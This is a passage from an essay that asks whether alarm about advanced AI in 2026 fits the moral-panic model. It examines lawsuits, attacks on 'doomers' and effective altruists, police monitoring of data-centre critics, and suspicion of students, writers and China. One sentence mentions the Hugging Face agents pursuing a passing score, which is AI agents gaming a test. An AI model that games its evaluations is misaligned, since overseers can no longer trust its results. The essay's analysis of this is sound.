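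Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that an earlier round of voluntary slowdowns that summer was a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and should use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place. Companies can also end a voluntary slowdown whenever they like.

### Customers who sued over the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them for agreeing to slow AI progress. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they hope to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They argue that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable, so an agreement between rivals to slow down harms consumers much as price fixing would.

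The subscribers say that most of the coordination happened on 12 September. That day, Amodei published his essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly endorsed his proposals. The subscribers cite the employees' July statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier. They object to the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself for safety, or asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

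A judge will have to decide whether four public statements amount to an agreement. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let the companies collaborate in this way.

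The subscribers' theory conflicts with the inverted panic, because Luccioni and LaCroix think alarm helps the companies build faster, while the subscribers accuse the companies of using it to build more slowly. But the suit does reveal a weakness in treating collective slowdowns as evidence of good faith. Amodei himself recommends coordination because it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so supporting it is a poor test of a company's sincerity.

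The subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, also sees a danger, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. President Trump was more sceptical and asked why industry leaders would want rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right about what strong regulation would do, the leaders who call for it are either sincere or badly misjudging how to get rules that favour them.

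### Telling alarm from advertising

The date of a warning is one clue to whether it is sincere. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he was working on the risks of AI as early as 2016, well before he helped found Anthropic. If so, his warning cannot have started as an advertisement for the company's products, although it may have become one since.

A company's openness to outside checks is a better clue to its sincerity. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving evaluators from other organisations roughly the access that its employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its promises and report incidents. A company that was only pretending to worry would risk being exposed by letting them in. But the arrangement is voluntary, and its value depends on what the evaluators are free to publish.

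Profit is weaker evidence than the critics assume, because Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is supposed to be profitable. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. The theory is that rivals will copy caution if it attracts staff and customers. A rise in the share price after a safety announcement would be a sign of success on this theory and a sign of hype on Luccioni and LaCroix's, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

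Cases where safety and profit conflict are the revealing ones. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead at many points, but he also calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had earlier proposed, in June 2026, a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that proposal. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, he says of Amodei, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead." Amodei may be sincere about both the danger and the wish to build. That would be uncomfortable, but it isn't contradictory if he believes that someone more careless would otherwise take the lead.

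### Accuser and accused

Altman and Amodei's critics therefore accuse them of incompatible things over the same warning. The nonprofits in San Francisco think the executives are reckless because they mean what they say and are building the technology anyway. Bender thinks they are salesmen who exaggerate. The Mods' critics in 1964, by contrast, all accused them of the same broken windows and fights.

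An executive who raises the alarm also gets some say over where the blame goes. Amodei attributes the danger to misaligned systems and a commercial "race to the bottom", and his remedy leaves Anthropic in business. In November he set out five principles for American legislation. Lifland, who disagrees with him about a pause, fully supports the first three: risk assessments, mandatory testing and evaluators inside the companies. The Mods, by contrast, were not consulted on the Malicious Damage Act, which Parliament passed in the summer of 1964 partly in response to the seaside fights.

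## Are AI researchers cast as the folk devil?

Some people condemn AI researchers for building AI, and others condemn them for warning about it. The same researcher can do both. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic helped set off the alarm of September 2026, had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI.

### The reckless scientist

Fiction offers a ready-made model for casting the people who build AI as villains. Mary Shelley's Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature and abandons it in horror, and it later kills people he loves. Hagy (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein*, quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complaining that Frankenstein, along with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the Terminator, still "haunts our nightmares".

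AI's critics seldom cast researchers as a group in the role of folk devil. The state and nonprofit lawsuits over dangerous models are against companies. The document that police say they found on the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home listed executives and investors. Some YouTube commenters blamed programmers, but others blamed companies and users. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest when they compare AI engineers to alchemists, though they are mainly accusing the engineers of ignorance.

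Coxon blames competition rather than his colleagues, although he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is over, which sounds damning for anyone who believes it and stays. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he says, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead.

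Coxon's former colleagues largely took his side. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Coxon's announcement had 169 million views within five days. Leaving two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested helped his credibility, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

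The people who mocked Coxon thought he had nothing to fear. In *The Birth of a Panic*, an article for the conservative site PJ Media, Thorne (2026) wrote that Coxon had "flounced" from his job, "afeared of the monster he had been helping to build". Thorne uses the allusion to Frankenstein as a joke, which makes Coxon look silly for fearing the monster rather than guilty of making it.

### "Paid to be doomers"

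Much of the language now used against researchers who warn about AI was already in Andreessen's (2023) essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published that June. Andreessen called the concern a "full-blown moral panic" and divided the people behind it into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". Economists took these names from the American prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s, when devout Christians sincerely wanted alcohol banned and smugglers made a fortune from the ban. Andreessen's Baptists are true believers ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and his bootleggers are chief executives who want regulations to keep out competitors.

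He then described many of the Baptists as bootleggers. Anyone who received a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" was probably a bootlegger, he wrote, and professional AI safety experts and ethicists were "paid to be doomers". He compared the believers to California's cults, including the Manson Family. To criticize people who build AI and also warn about it, he quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's jibe about Oppenheimer, that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin".

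Andreessen's explanations cover nearly everyone who worries about AI. A paid researcher is a bootlegger, an unpaid one may be in a cult, and an engineer who expresses regret is boasting. By the same reasoning, a venture capitalist with money in AI is paid to be optimistic. Andreessen also argues on the merits that AI has no goals because it is not alive. The Hugging Face agents later provided a counterexample, since they were plainly pursuing a passing score without being alive.

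The scholar Alan Jacobs annotated Andreessen's essay and followed one of the links it gave as evidence that universities pay people to attack AI. The link led to researchers already employed at Stanford, who had found many benefits as well as some causes for concern. Jacobs also objected to the use of Yudkowsky, "scarcely a typical critic", to represent everyone who worries about AI. People often create stereotypes this way, because a group's most extreme member is usually the easiest to remember.

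In his manifesto that October, Andreessen wrote that "Our enemies are not bad people—but rather bad ideas". According to 404 Media, the ideas included "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", which he described as part of a six-decade "demoralization campaign". The disclaimer is to his credit, but he also called slowing AI down "a form of murder", which implies that the people responsible are murderers. Fortune (2023) quotes him naming another enemy, the credentialed expert "playing God with everyone else's lives". Andreessen was accusing people who would restrain technology of something more often said of creators like Frankenstein.

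Some of the other attacks that year made better points. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* called the people warning about AI "secular doomsday preachers", but it also checked one of their favourite statistics. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against harmful technology, had publicised a claim that half of AI researchers saw a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Only 3 per cent of the 4,271 experts contacted for the survey had answered that question. This is a fair criticism of something Harris did, and it doesn't depend on calling him a preacher.

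### Legionnaires of the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, went further than Andreessen in September 2025. He gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver whose rise, in Christian tradition, begins the end times. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes his theory from recordings. Thiel expects the Antichrist to gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a biblical phrase. Frightened people would then accept a world government with the power to stop science. He named Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of the Antichrist's "legionnaires".

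Thiel himself connected the two hostile images of the researcher. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he said that in earlier centuries the Antichrist would have been "a Dr. Strangelove", a scientist doing "evil crazy science". Now, he said, the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Cohen's folk devils are types, and the words "someone like" turn these two individuals into examples of one.

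Even so, Thiel does not call these people evil. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that a later essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe portrays the legionnaires as dangerously naive people who serve the Antichrist without knowing it. Lichtenberg points out that the theory still shuts down debate, since nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith if its supporters are working for the Antichrist. The theory is also convenient for Thiel, because his Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his companies.

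According to Baker's *The Church of Silicon*, Thiel had funded Yudkowsky's research for years. Yudkowsky replied publicly that authorities from several Christian denominations had found Thiel's views incompatible with conventional Christian belief. *Greta Thunberg is the Antichrist?* (Dolgert, 2026) notes that Thiel's lectures cost $200 each, so their original audience was hardly the general public. Most people heard of his theory through leaks, often in articles that mocked it.

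### Effective altruism becomes the enemy

Similar accusations soon came from the American government. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). The following month, according to Fortune (2025), he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruists.

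Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities. Its followers took up causes such as malaria and farm animals, and many later turned to AI safety. The movement's reputation suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known donor, was convicted of fraud over his cryptocurrency exchange.

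The campaign against effective altruism intensified in the week after Amodei's September 2026 essay. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that President Trump grouped fears about AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments.

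A memo then circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a Trump political adviser outside the White House wrote it to portray effective altruism as cultish and out of touch. The memo accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It also mentioned abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds". It named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as builders of the network. Both deny being effective altruists.

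The memo is the closest that anyone has come to making AI researchers into folk devils. Some effective altruists do worry about the welfare of shrimp, and in the memo this concern instantly identifies the whole type, much as the fur-collared anorak did in 1964. The memo attacks what these people value and presents them as a danger to family and nation. But its author was writing for one side in American politics, and the other side generally did not see them as villains. There were exceptions, including a Democratic donor with money in an AI company, who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

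### The theory of an orchestrated panic

Thorne takes the suspicion further, wondering how "some guy no one had ever heard of" could dominate the news so quickly. He places the AI alarm in a series of "waves of hysteria" that includes climate change, "systemic racism", COVID and data centres. "None of this is an accident, of course," the article says, and it quotes the physicist Andrew Côté, who believes that nearly every recent moral panic is "a politically funded operation". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks likewise suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

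The speed has simpler explanations. An insider had given up shares to say that his employer might help kill everyone, and a senior colleague had publicly agreed with him. The Hugging Face break-in had happened only two months earlier. Thorne's theory also meets Benjamin Dow's definition of a conspiracy theory, because it involves a secret plan with a harmful aim.

The complaint about money has more substance. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* reports that the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI, pays reporters an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports. It also places journalists in major newsrooms and funds their salaries. Readers should know this, because a funder can influence which stories get written. But a grant doesn't make a story false, and the figures come from Tarbell's own public accounts, which suggests it isn't hiding the funding.

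### The TESCREAL critique

Researchers also face an attack from the left. Gebru and Torres, a computer scientist and a philosopher, coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven overlapping ideologies:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.
- **Extropianism:** an optimistic branch of transhumanism that hopes for endless improvement.
- **Singularitarianism:** machines will become superintelligent, and people should try to make this go well.
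- **Cosmism:** intelligent life should spread through space and transform itself along the way.
- **Rationalism:** here, an online movement for better reasoning in which Yudkowsky is a central figure.
- **Effective altruism:** the movement for doing the most good.
- **Longtermism:** protecting people who may live in the distant future is a leading moral priority.

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas help explain why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. They trace the ideas to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which aimed to improve humanity through selective breeding, and say that its racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those building AI. In their view, talk of "safety" and of "benefiting humanity" helps these people evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They want researchers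 to build systems for defined tasks, which can be tested for safety.

Transhumanists and effective altruists have replied that the acronym TESCREAL lumps very different people together, and some have called it a left-wing conspiracy theory. The first objection is strong. Bareis and colleagues, who cite the TESCREAL paper, say that Musk, Thiel, Andreessen, Altman, Bostrom and Ord all come from the longtermist movement. But Andreessen lists "existential risk" among his enemies, and Thiel thinks Bostrom is helping the Antichrist. Dolgert, a political scientist, treats Thiel's talk of apocalypse as typical of TESCREAL thinkers, which puts Thiel under the same label as the people he denounces.

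The grouping has some historical basis, since Thiel gave Yudkowsky money. But people who once shared a patron can come to want opposite things, and a policy that would please Andreessen would horrify Yudkowsky. In a guide to the paper, Globaia cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

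The second objection is weaker. Gebru and Torres are describing an ideology, and an ideology can shape an industry without a secret plot. But it is unfair to use their argument to judge individuals by where their ideas came from. An engineer who wants to stop a model from deceiving its users may never have heard of cosmism, and the engineer's work should be judged on its merits.

### Odd, but well connected

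The hostile portraits match the five features of a folk devil to different degrees. Only the last column below concerns the target's actual standing.

| Target | Identifiable | No redeeming traits | Blamed for character or intent | Stands for wider decline | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless builder | By profession only | No, leaving earns respect | Seldom | Seldom | No |
| Paid "doomer" | Yes | No, some are sincere | Yes, greed or fanaticism | Yes, decades of demoralisation | Partly |
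| Legionnaire of the Antichrist | Yes, with named examples | No, they mean well | No, they are naive | Yes, the end times | Partly |
| Effective altruist | Yes | Nearly | Yes, alien values | Yes, threatened families and nation | Partly |
| Organiser of panics | Vaguely | Yes | Yes, a hidden plan | Yes, national decline | No |
| TESCREAL believer | Loosely | Nearly | Yes, inherited prejudice | Yes, revived eugenics | Partly |

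AI safety advocates have a reputation for being odd, which can matter more than money in politics. When some of Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and the president, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird", a senior official told Curi and Caputo. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium, but traces much of their money to a small circle of donors, according to Fortune. Many of the groups might struggle if a few of those donors lost interest.

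On the other hand, the donors are very rich, while the defendants at Clacton were poor and barely schooled. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Effective altruists were prominent among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and many now work on safety at the frontier companies. A 2024 survey described by Forlini found that effective altruists were mostly white, male and highly educated, with an average age of 32.

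Governments have listened to them too. Bareis and colleagues report that Yoshua Bengio became chair of a European Commission working group on rules for general-purpose AI in 2024. In the same year, the Center for AI Safety helped draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm, but the state's Democratic governor vetoed it. Advocates who can help draft a bill have considerable power, but evidently less than the name "Doomer Industrial Complex" implies. People also exaggerated the power of the Mods, who had less of it.

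They also have good access to public debate, which Cohen thought a folk devil should preferably lack. Yudkowsky can publish a book about extinction and answer Thiel in public, and Coxon reached a very large audience with seven posts. A junior researcher without a following may be much easier to hurt, but the accusers have mostly targeted famous people and the movement as a whole.

Most of this hostility comes from people who reject the concern about advanced AI and attack those who express it. Their targets therefore can't be the folk devil that the concern itself would need to be a classic moral panic. A voter who fears extinction is unlikely to be angry with Yudkowsky for fearing it too. If the "doomer" is a folk devil, the panic is about people who want to slow AI down, and Trump's "sick conspiracy" would fit it well. But that panic would have trouble meeting the consensus criterion, because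 most Americans in the AP-NORC survey also wanted AI to develop more slowly.

Among those who attack AI researchers, only Gebru and Torres clearly share the concern about AI, though not the focus on extinction. They blame some of the people who build AI and some of the people who warn about it, and see both as part of the same movement. Of these attacks, theirs is the least clear about exactly whom it targets.

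## Are less powerful people targeted as well?

Less powerful people are accused too, sometimes with serious consequences, but hardly anyone blames them for the dangers of advanced AI. Those accused include several of Cohen's soft targets: residents who protest against data centres, students, writers and artists, and people with ties to China. A first-year student whose essay software has flagged as machine-written can't hire lawyers, as Sam Altman can, or respond in front of a large audience, as Eliezer Yudkowsky can to Peter Thiel.

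### A bulletin from Philadelphia

In December 2025 analysts at the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, part of the Philadelphia Police Department, sent other police agencies a bulletin warning that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. The center is one of about 80 "fusion centers", which American authorities created after the attacks of September 2001 to help federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. The Intercept obtained the bulletin and described it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026).

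The analysts admitted to "a lack of specific information on plans to target AI data centers" in the area. They cited an anarchist blog post calling for a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, with a cartoon of an old-fashioned computer pierced by arrows. They also cited a Facebook meme about feeling "morally obligated to sabotage AI data center infrastructure". The Intercept found versions of the meme in posts unrelated to any particular building. More worryingly, the analysts said that people commenting on the meme had discussed a proposed Amazon data centre as a "potential target", and that users of an online image board had talked about explosives.

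The analysts also listed signs that the threat was growing: small acts of vandalism, calls for boycotts, "more disruptive First Amendment activity" (speech and protest that the American constitution protects) and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". By that list, household complaints about electricity bills can count as evidence of a terrorist threat. Once people have heard of a danger, they start to read ambiguous or ordinary events as signs of it, which Cohen called sensitisation.

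A police spokesperson replied that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not characterise lawful speech as criminal. That may be how the analysts saw it. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in the city, thought they had made popular local complaints look like "a breeding ground for something more sinister". He hoped the extra scrutiny would not discourage people from speaking. Still, the bulletin can't create a folk devil by itself, because the public has to recognise the type and the analysts had marked the bulletin "for official use only".

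### A new kind of extremist

WIRED's May 2026 story *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* drew on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centers. Analysts in New York also raised concerns, predicting that AI could bring large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED could not find the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in any public FBI or Homeland Security guide to extremism.

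The New York analysts also expected "paranoid views regarding AI" to spread after the trial of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of a small group preoccupied with existential risk. Prosecutors have charged three of its members with murder. WIRED points out that many alignment researchers and frontier AI companies share a milder version of the group's fears. An unknown person who posts the same opinions as Dario Amodei's essays is more likely than he is to be taken for a fanatic and put under surveillance.

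The mildest members of the category were people who attended public meetings. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* reports that several fusion centers were tracking town halls and budget committees where residents complained about data centres. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend violence and other federal crimes. The Miami Herald, citing WIRED, reports that authorities have removed or arrested speakers at data centre hearings in at least six states.

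Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* objects that officials are treating worries about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power as a single obstacle to progress. The objection is fair, but there has been real violence against technology. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, documents arson, sabotage of power lines and attacks on people in Europe and the Americas, mostly by anarchist cells and lone individuals. Lubrano thinks this violence will probably continue and could escalate, but argues that lawful critics "should not be demonised, criminalised, or treated as deluded technophobes", partly because state surveillance of peaceful critics supports violent groups' claim that technology serves a state bent on surveillance.

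Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups want the government to classify AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. The change would let companies and federal police exchange more information about American citizens, and Boguslaw's unnamed sources predict that it would mainly increase surveillance of AI's critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called for the classification in August, giving as its reason that nearly every other critical industry now depends on AI.

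### From extremists to traitors

In the summer of 2026 some Republicans in Congress began to suspect China of trying to influence American debates about AI. On 10 June OpenAI published a report on China-linked influence operations that had targeted these debates. The policy institute FDD (2026) thinks this fits an older pattern, since China ran covert accounts in 2022 that posed as Texans and opposed rare earth processing plants. Also on 10 June, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign attempts to manipulate opinion on data centres (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). His letter named Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits, and said the Chinese government was ultimately paying for them.

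Cotton also wrote that Americans "certainly have valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources. Six members of the House of Representatives followed with their own letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They asked whether groups campaigning on AI had disclosed their foreign funding and registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who do political work for a foreign government. A group can settle those questions by opening its accounts. So far the suspicion is about the groups' conduct, and some of it may turn out to be justified.

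The claim that foreign money explains the opposition is much harder to support. *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (Hampton, 2026) cites a Gallup survey in which 71 per cent of Americans, including 63 per cent of Republicans, opposed a data centre in their area. Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who wants to build a data centre in Utah, claimed that China was paying his opponents. He later conceded that he had "no evidence", and two of the groups he named sued him and Fox for defamation.

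President Trump's accusations were much broader than Cotton's. On 14 September, in the same burst of posts as his "SICK conspiracy" remark, he warned "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, quotes another post, in which Trump called people who say that AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for a neighbourhood "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause".

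The word "evil" condemns people's character, and the president's post puts chief executives who fear runaway AI in the same category as neighbours who don't want a noisy data centre nearby. According to Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a 'conspiracy'* (2026), the president was answering calls for oversight from Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. These men can withstand a president's anger, but a retired couple with a lawn sign may take the word "traitor" more seriously, particularly if their local police already monitor social media for criticism of data centres.

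Two days later the Justice Department publicly reminded people that anyone who demonstrates as the agent of a foreign power must register or risk up to five years in prison. Klippenstein calls this a declaration of war on AI's opponents and says it covers anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals. The wording Hampton quotes is narrower, because it applies to people acting as agents, and a farmer does not become China's agent by holding the same opinion as China. The department also named nobody, did not mention AI and affirmed the right to free speech. The timing makes Klippenstein's suspicion reasonable, but it is the only direct link between the warning and the posts.

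A protester has little power alone and can't stop an officer from escorting her out of a hearing. Together, though, voters like her won nearly every local ballot in November. Like the "doomers", protesters are attacked for opposing AI rather than for making it dangerous.

### Students and the homework question

The hostility toward students comes from people who are worried about AI. Picardo finds that school staff feel powerless over extinction, so they usually talk about homework instead. Some departments have moved assessment into the classroom, and others are buying software marketed as able to detect machine-written text. Teachers would have to deal with chatbot essays even if nobody had mentioned extinction. But people who can't act on a large fear can easily become stricter about the small matters they control. Picardo expects the rules schools write now to outlast the panic.

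Luccioni and LaCroix think universities have put students in a double bind. Administrators promote AI and build it into courses, as Ohio State University does with its "AI Fluency" programme. They then punish AI-assisted coursework under rules that are often unclear about what counts as a violation. In their view, commentators blame "student moral decay" for a problem caused by incoherent university policies. They are right that the policies are incoherent, but a student who hands in a chatbot's essay as her own is still deceiving her teacher.

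Being suspected of using AI is worse for a student who wrote every word herself. Luccioni and LaCroix cite early studies that found AI detectors biased against non-native speakers, and note that OpenAI withdrew its own detector because it was not accurate enough. Most other detectors are commercial products whose workings outsiders cannot inspect.

A small bias in a detector can matter a great deal, as some invented figures show. Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, of which a chatbot wrote 100. A detector catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 900 honest essays, which is 18. Nearly one in five of the 98 students flagged is therefore innocent. Now suppose another 1,000 essays come from students writing in a second language, who cheat just as often, but the detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of their honest essays. It flags 90 innocent students along with the 80 guilty ones,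 so more than half the accusations are false, and a teacher who sees only the flags cannot tell which.

A student in this position has very little power, and her accusers are judging her honesty as well as her essay. Yet they are accusing her of cheating, and nobody thinks that she is bringing about mass unemployment or the end of the world by using a chatbot. Students are also among AI's critics, and Luccioni and LaCroix report that some have been booing any mention of it at graduation ceremonies.

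### Writers under suspicion

Writers are also accused of using AI, but with fewer formal protections than students. A university usually has a committee and a right of appeal, whereas a novelist may first hear the accusation from strangers online. Luccioni and LaCroix describe "witch hunts" by amateur detectives who search published work for signs of AI, and report that suspected authors have lost book deals, places on literary prize lists and even jobs.

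They also report that the accusations have hurt Black and other nonwhite authors disproportionately. This would be important because it would mean that the suspicion follows an older pattern of marginality. But they give no rates, which would require knowing how many writers in each group had published work and how many of those had been accused. They explain more clearly why beginners are at risk. A newcomer lacks the recognisable style and earlier books with which an established author's new work can be compared. Drafts and notes may help her, but it is hard to prove that no machine was involved.

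Artists also have reasons both to use AI and to avoid it. Some video game artists say their employers force them to use it, and freelance illustrators and animators report losing work to it. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 99 per cent of visual artists disliked AI and 85 per cent refused to use it at all. People who feel that strongly probably hear an accusation of using AI as an accusation of betrayal, however the accused person used it.

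People accused of using AI are the closest that concern about AI comes to producing a classic folk devil. The accusers dislike the technology and treat its use as a moral stain, and some of the people they accuse are poor, unknown or already subject to prejudice. When a publisher cancels a new writer's contract over suspected AI use, the writer is harmed but the company that built the chatbot loses nothing. The company may be the official enemy, but it is distant and well defended, while a writer whose work looks suspicious is highly visible. Lubrano describes a related mechanism behind attacks on technology, citing a study which argues that people turn their grievances towards visible individuals and institutions because they struggle to trace harm by an AI system to a responsible person.

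Even so, the offence is small. Her accusers think she cheated her readers and perhaps helped to devalue an art. They do not blame her for misaligned agents or for what the frontier companies plan to build.

### China, Chinese firms and Chinese people

Suspicion of China does concern advanced AI itself, and some of it rests on specific allegations. In September 2026, for example, American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six named Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs. The companies can deny this, and engineers can look for evidence of it. OpenAI's report on influence operations also alleges particular acts. Companies the size of Alibaba also have the means to defend themselves.

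Cotton then turns in his letter from what people did to their affiliations. In May, Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted a panel on "the existential threat of AI", and Cotton complained that two of its four members were "Chinese government affiliates". One was a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Cotton called a "crown jewel" of China's strategy of combining military and civilian research. According to the letter, the university hosts defence laboratories, but Cotton did not accuse the professor of working in one or of saying anything false. Tsinghua is a state university, so any professor there could count as a government affiliate. A Chinese scientist who warns Americans about extinction can therefore look like part of a foreign campaign because of where he works.

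The rule would also work against people worried about AI, because an agreement to slow development would need China's participation, and somebody in China would have to argue for it.

Luccioni and LaCroix, citing work by McInerney, say that systemic anti-Asian racism runs through this kind of talk. Their own example is weak. The podcaster Tyler Cowen asked whether the world would be safer with America as the leading AI power than with China. That compares two governments, and a person could prefer either without disliking anyone for being Chinese. Cotton's treatment of the professor comes closer to suspicion based on origin, although Cotton objected to an employer, not an ethnicity.

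Blame can easily spread from powerful targets to less powerful ones because the word "Chinese" covers a government, a company, a professor and an engineer in California whose parents came from Shanghai. The government and the larger companies can readily reply to accusations, but the engineer has far fewer means to do so. Neither Cotton nor the six House members accused anyone like him. If colleagues began to treat him as a possible spy, though, he would be a soft target, unlike the government in Beijing. Fox News blamed China for the danger of AI in the coverage Hansen studied, and such coverage could start that suspicion.

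### Weak enough, but blamed for something else

These people are more like the Mods and Rockers in their marginality, the fifth feature, than any executive or famous researcher is. A wrongly accused student or a first-time novelist has little standing and few ways to reply. Protesters, however, are marginal only as individuals, and Chinese firms are hardly marginal at all.

The other features of a folk devil fit these groups unevenly. Accusers sometimes blame the character of all four, calling them cheats, frauds, traitors or agents. They also see most of the groups as signs of decline, with students as a sign that honesty is decaying and protesters as a sign that the nation is losing a race to China. Members are hard to identify. Mods chose to wear the anoraks that marked them out, but an AI detector can flag an honest student as a cheat, and a police analyst can mistake a fan of *Dune*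 for a terrorist. Accusers disagree about whether opponents of data centres have any redeeming traits. Even Cotton accepts that they have valid concerns, but the president does not.

None of these four groups is the folk devil in concern about advanced AI. The people who accuse the protesters mostly want more AI, and the students and writers are accused of using AI dishonestly. Only people with ties to China are blamed for the danger itself, and the main target of that blame is China, one of the most powerful states in the world.

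## Does a powerful target break the moral panic model?

People most directly blame the frontier companies, their leaders and the Chinese government for the danger from advanced AI, and all of them are powerful. If a folk devil has to be weak, none of them can be one, no matter how angry people are or how much they exaggerate. Sociologists disagree about whether a folk devil has to be weak. In *The Idea of Moral Panic*, David, Rohloff and colleagues list this among ten disputes still unresolved after the concept's first forty years.

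### Critcher against Cohen

Chas Critcher, a British media scholar, takes the strictest view. According to David and colleagues, he would reserve the term "moral panic" for cases in which elites reinforce their control by misrepresenting and scapegoating outsiders and underdogs. Under this definition, there cannot be a moral panic about the powerful.

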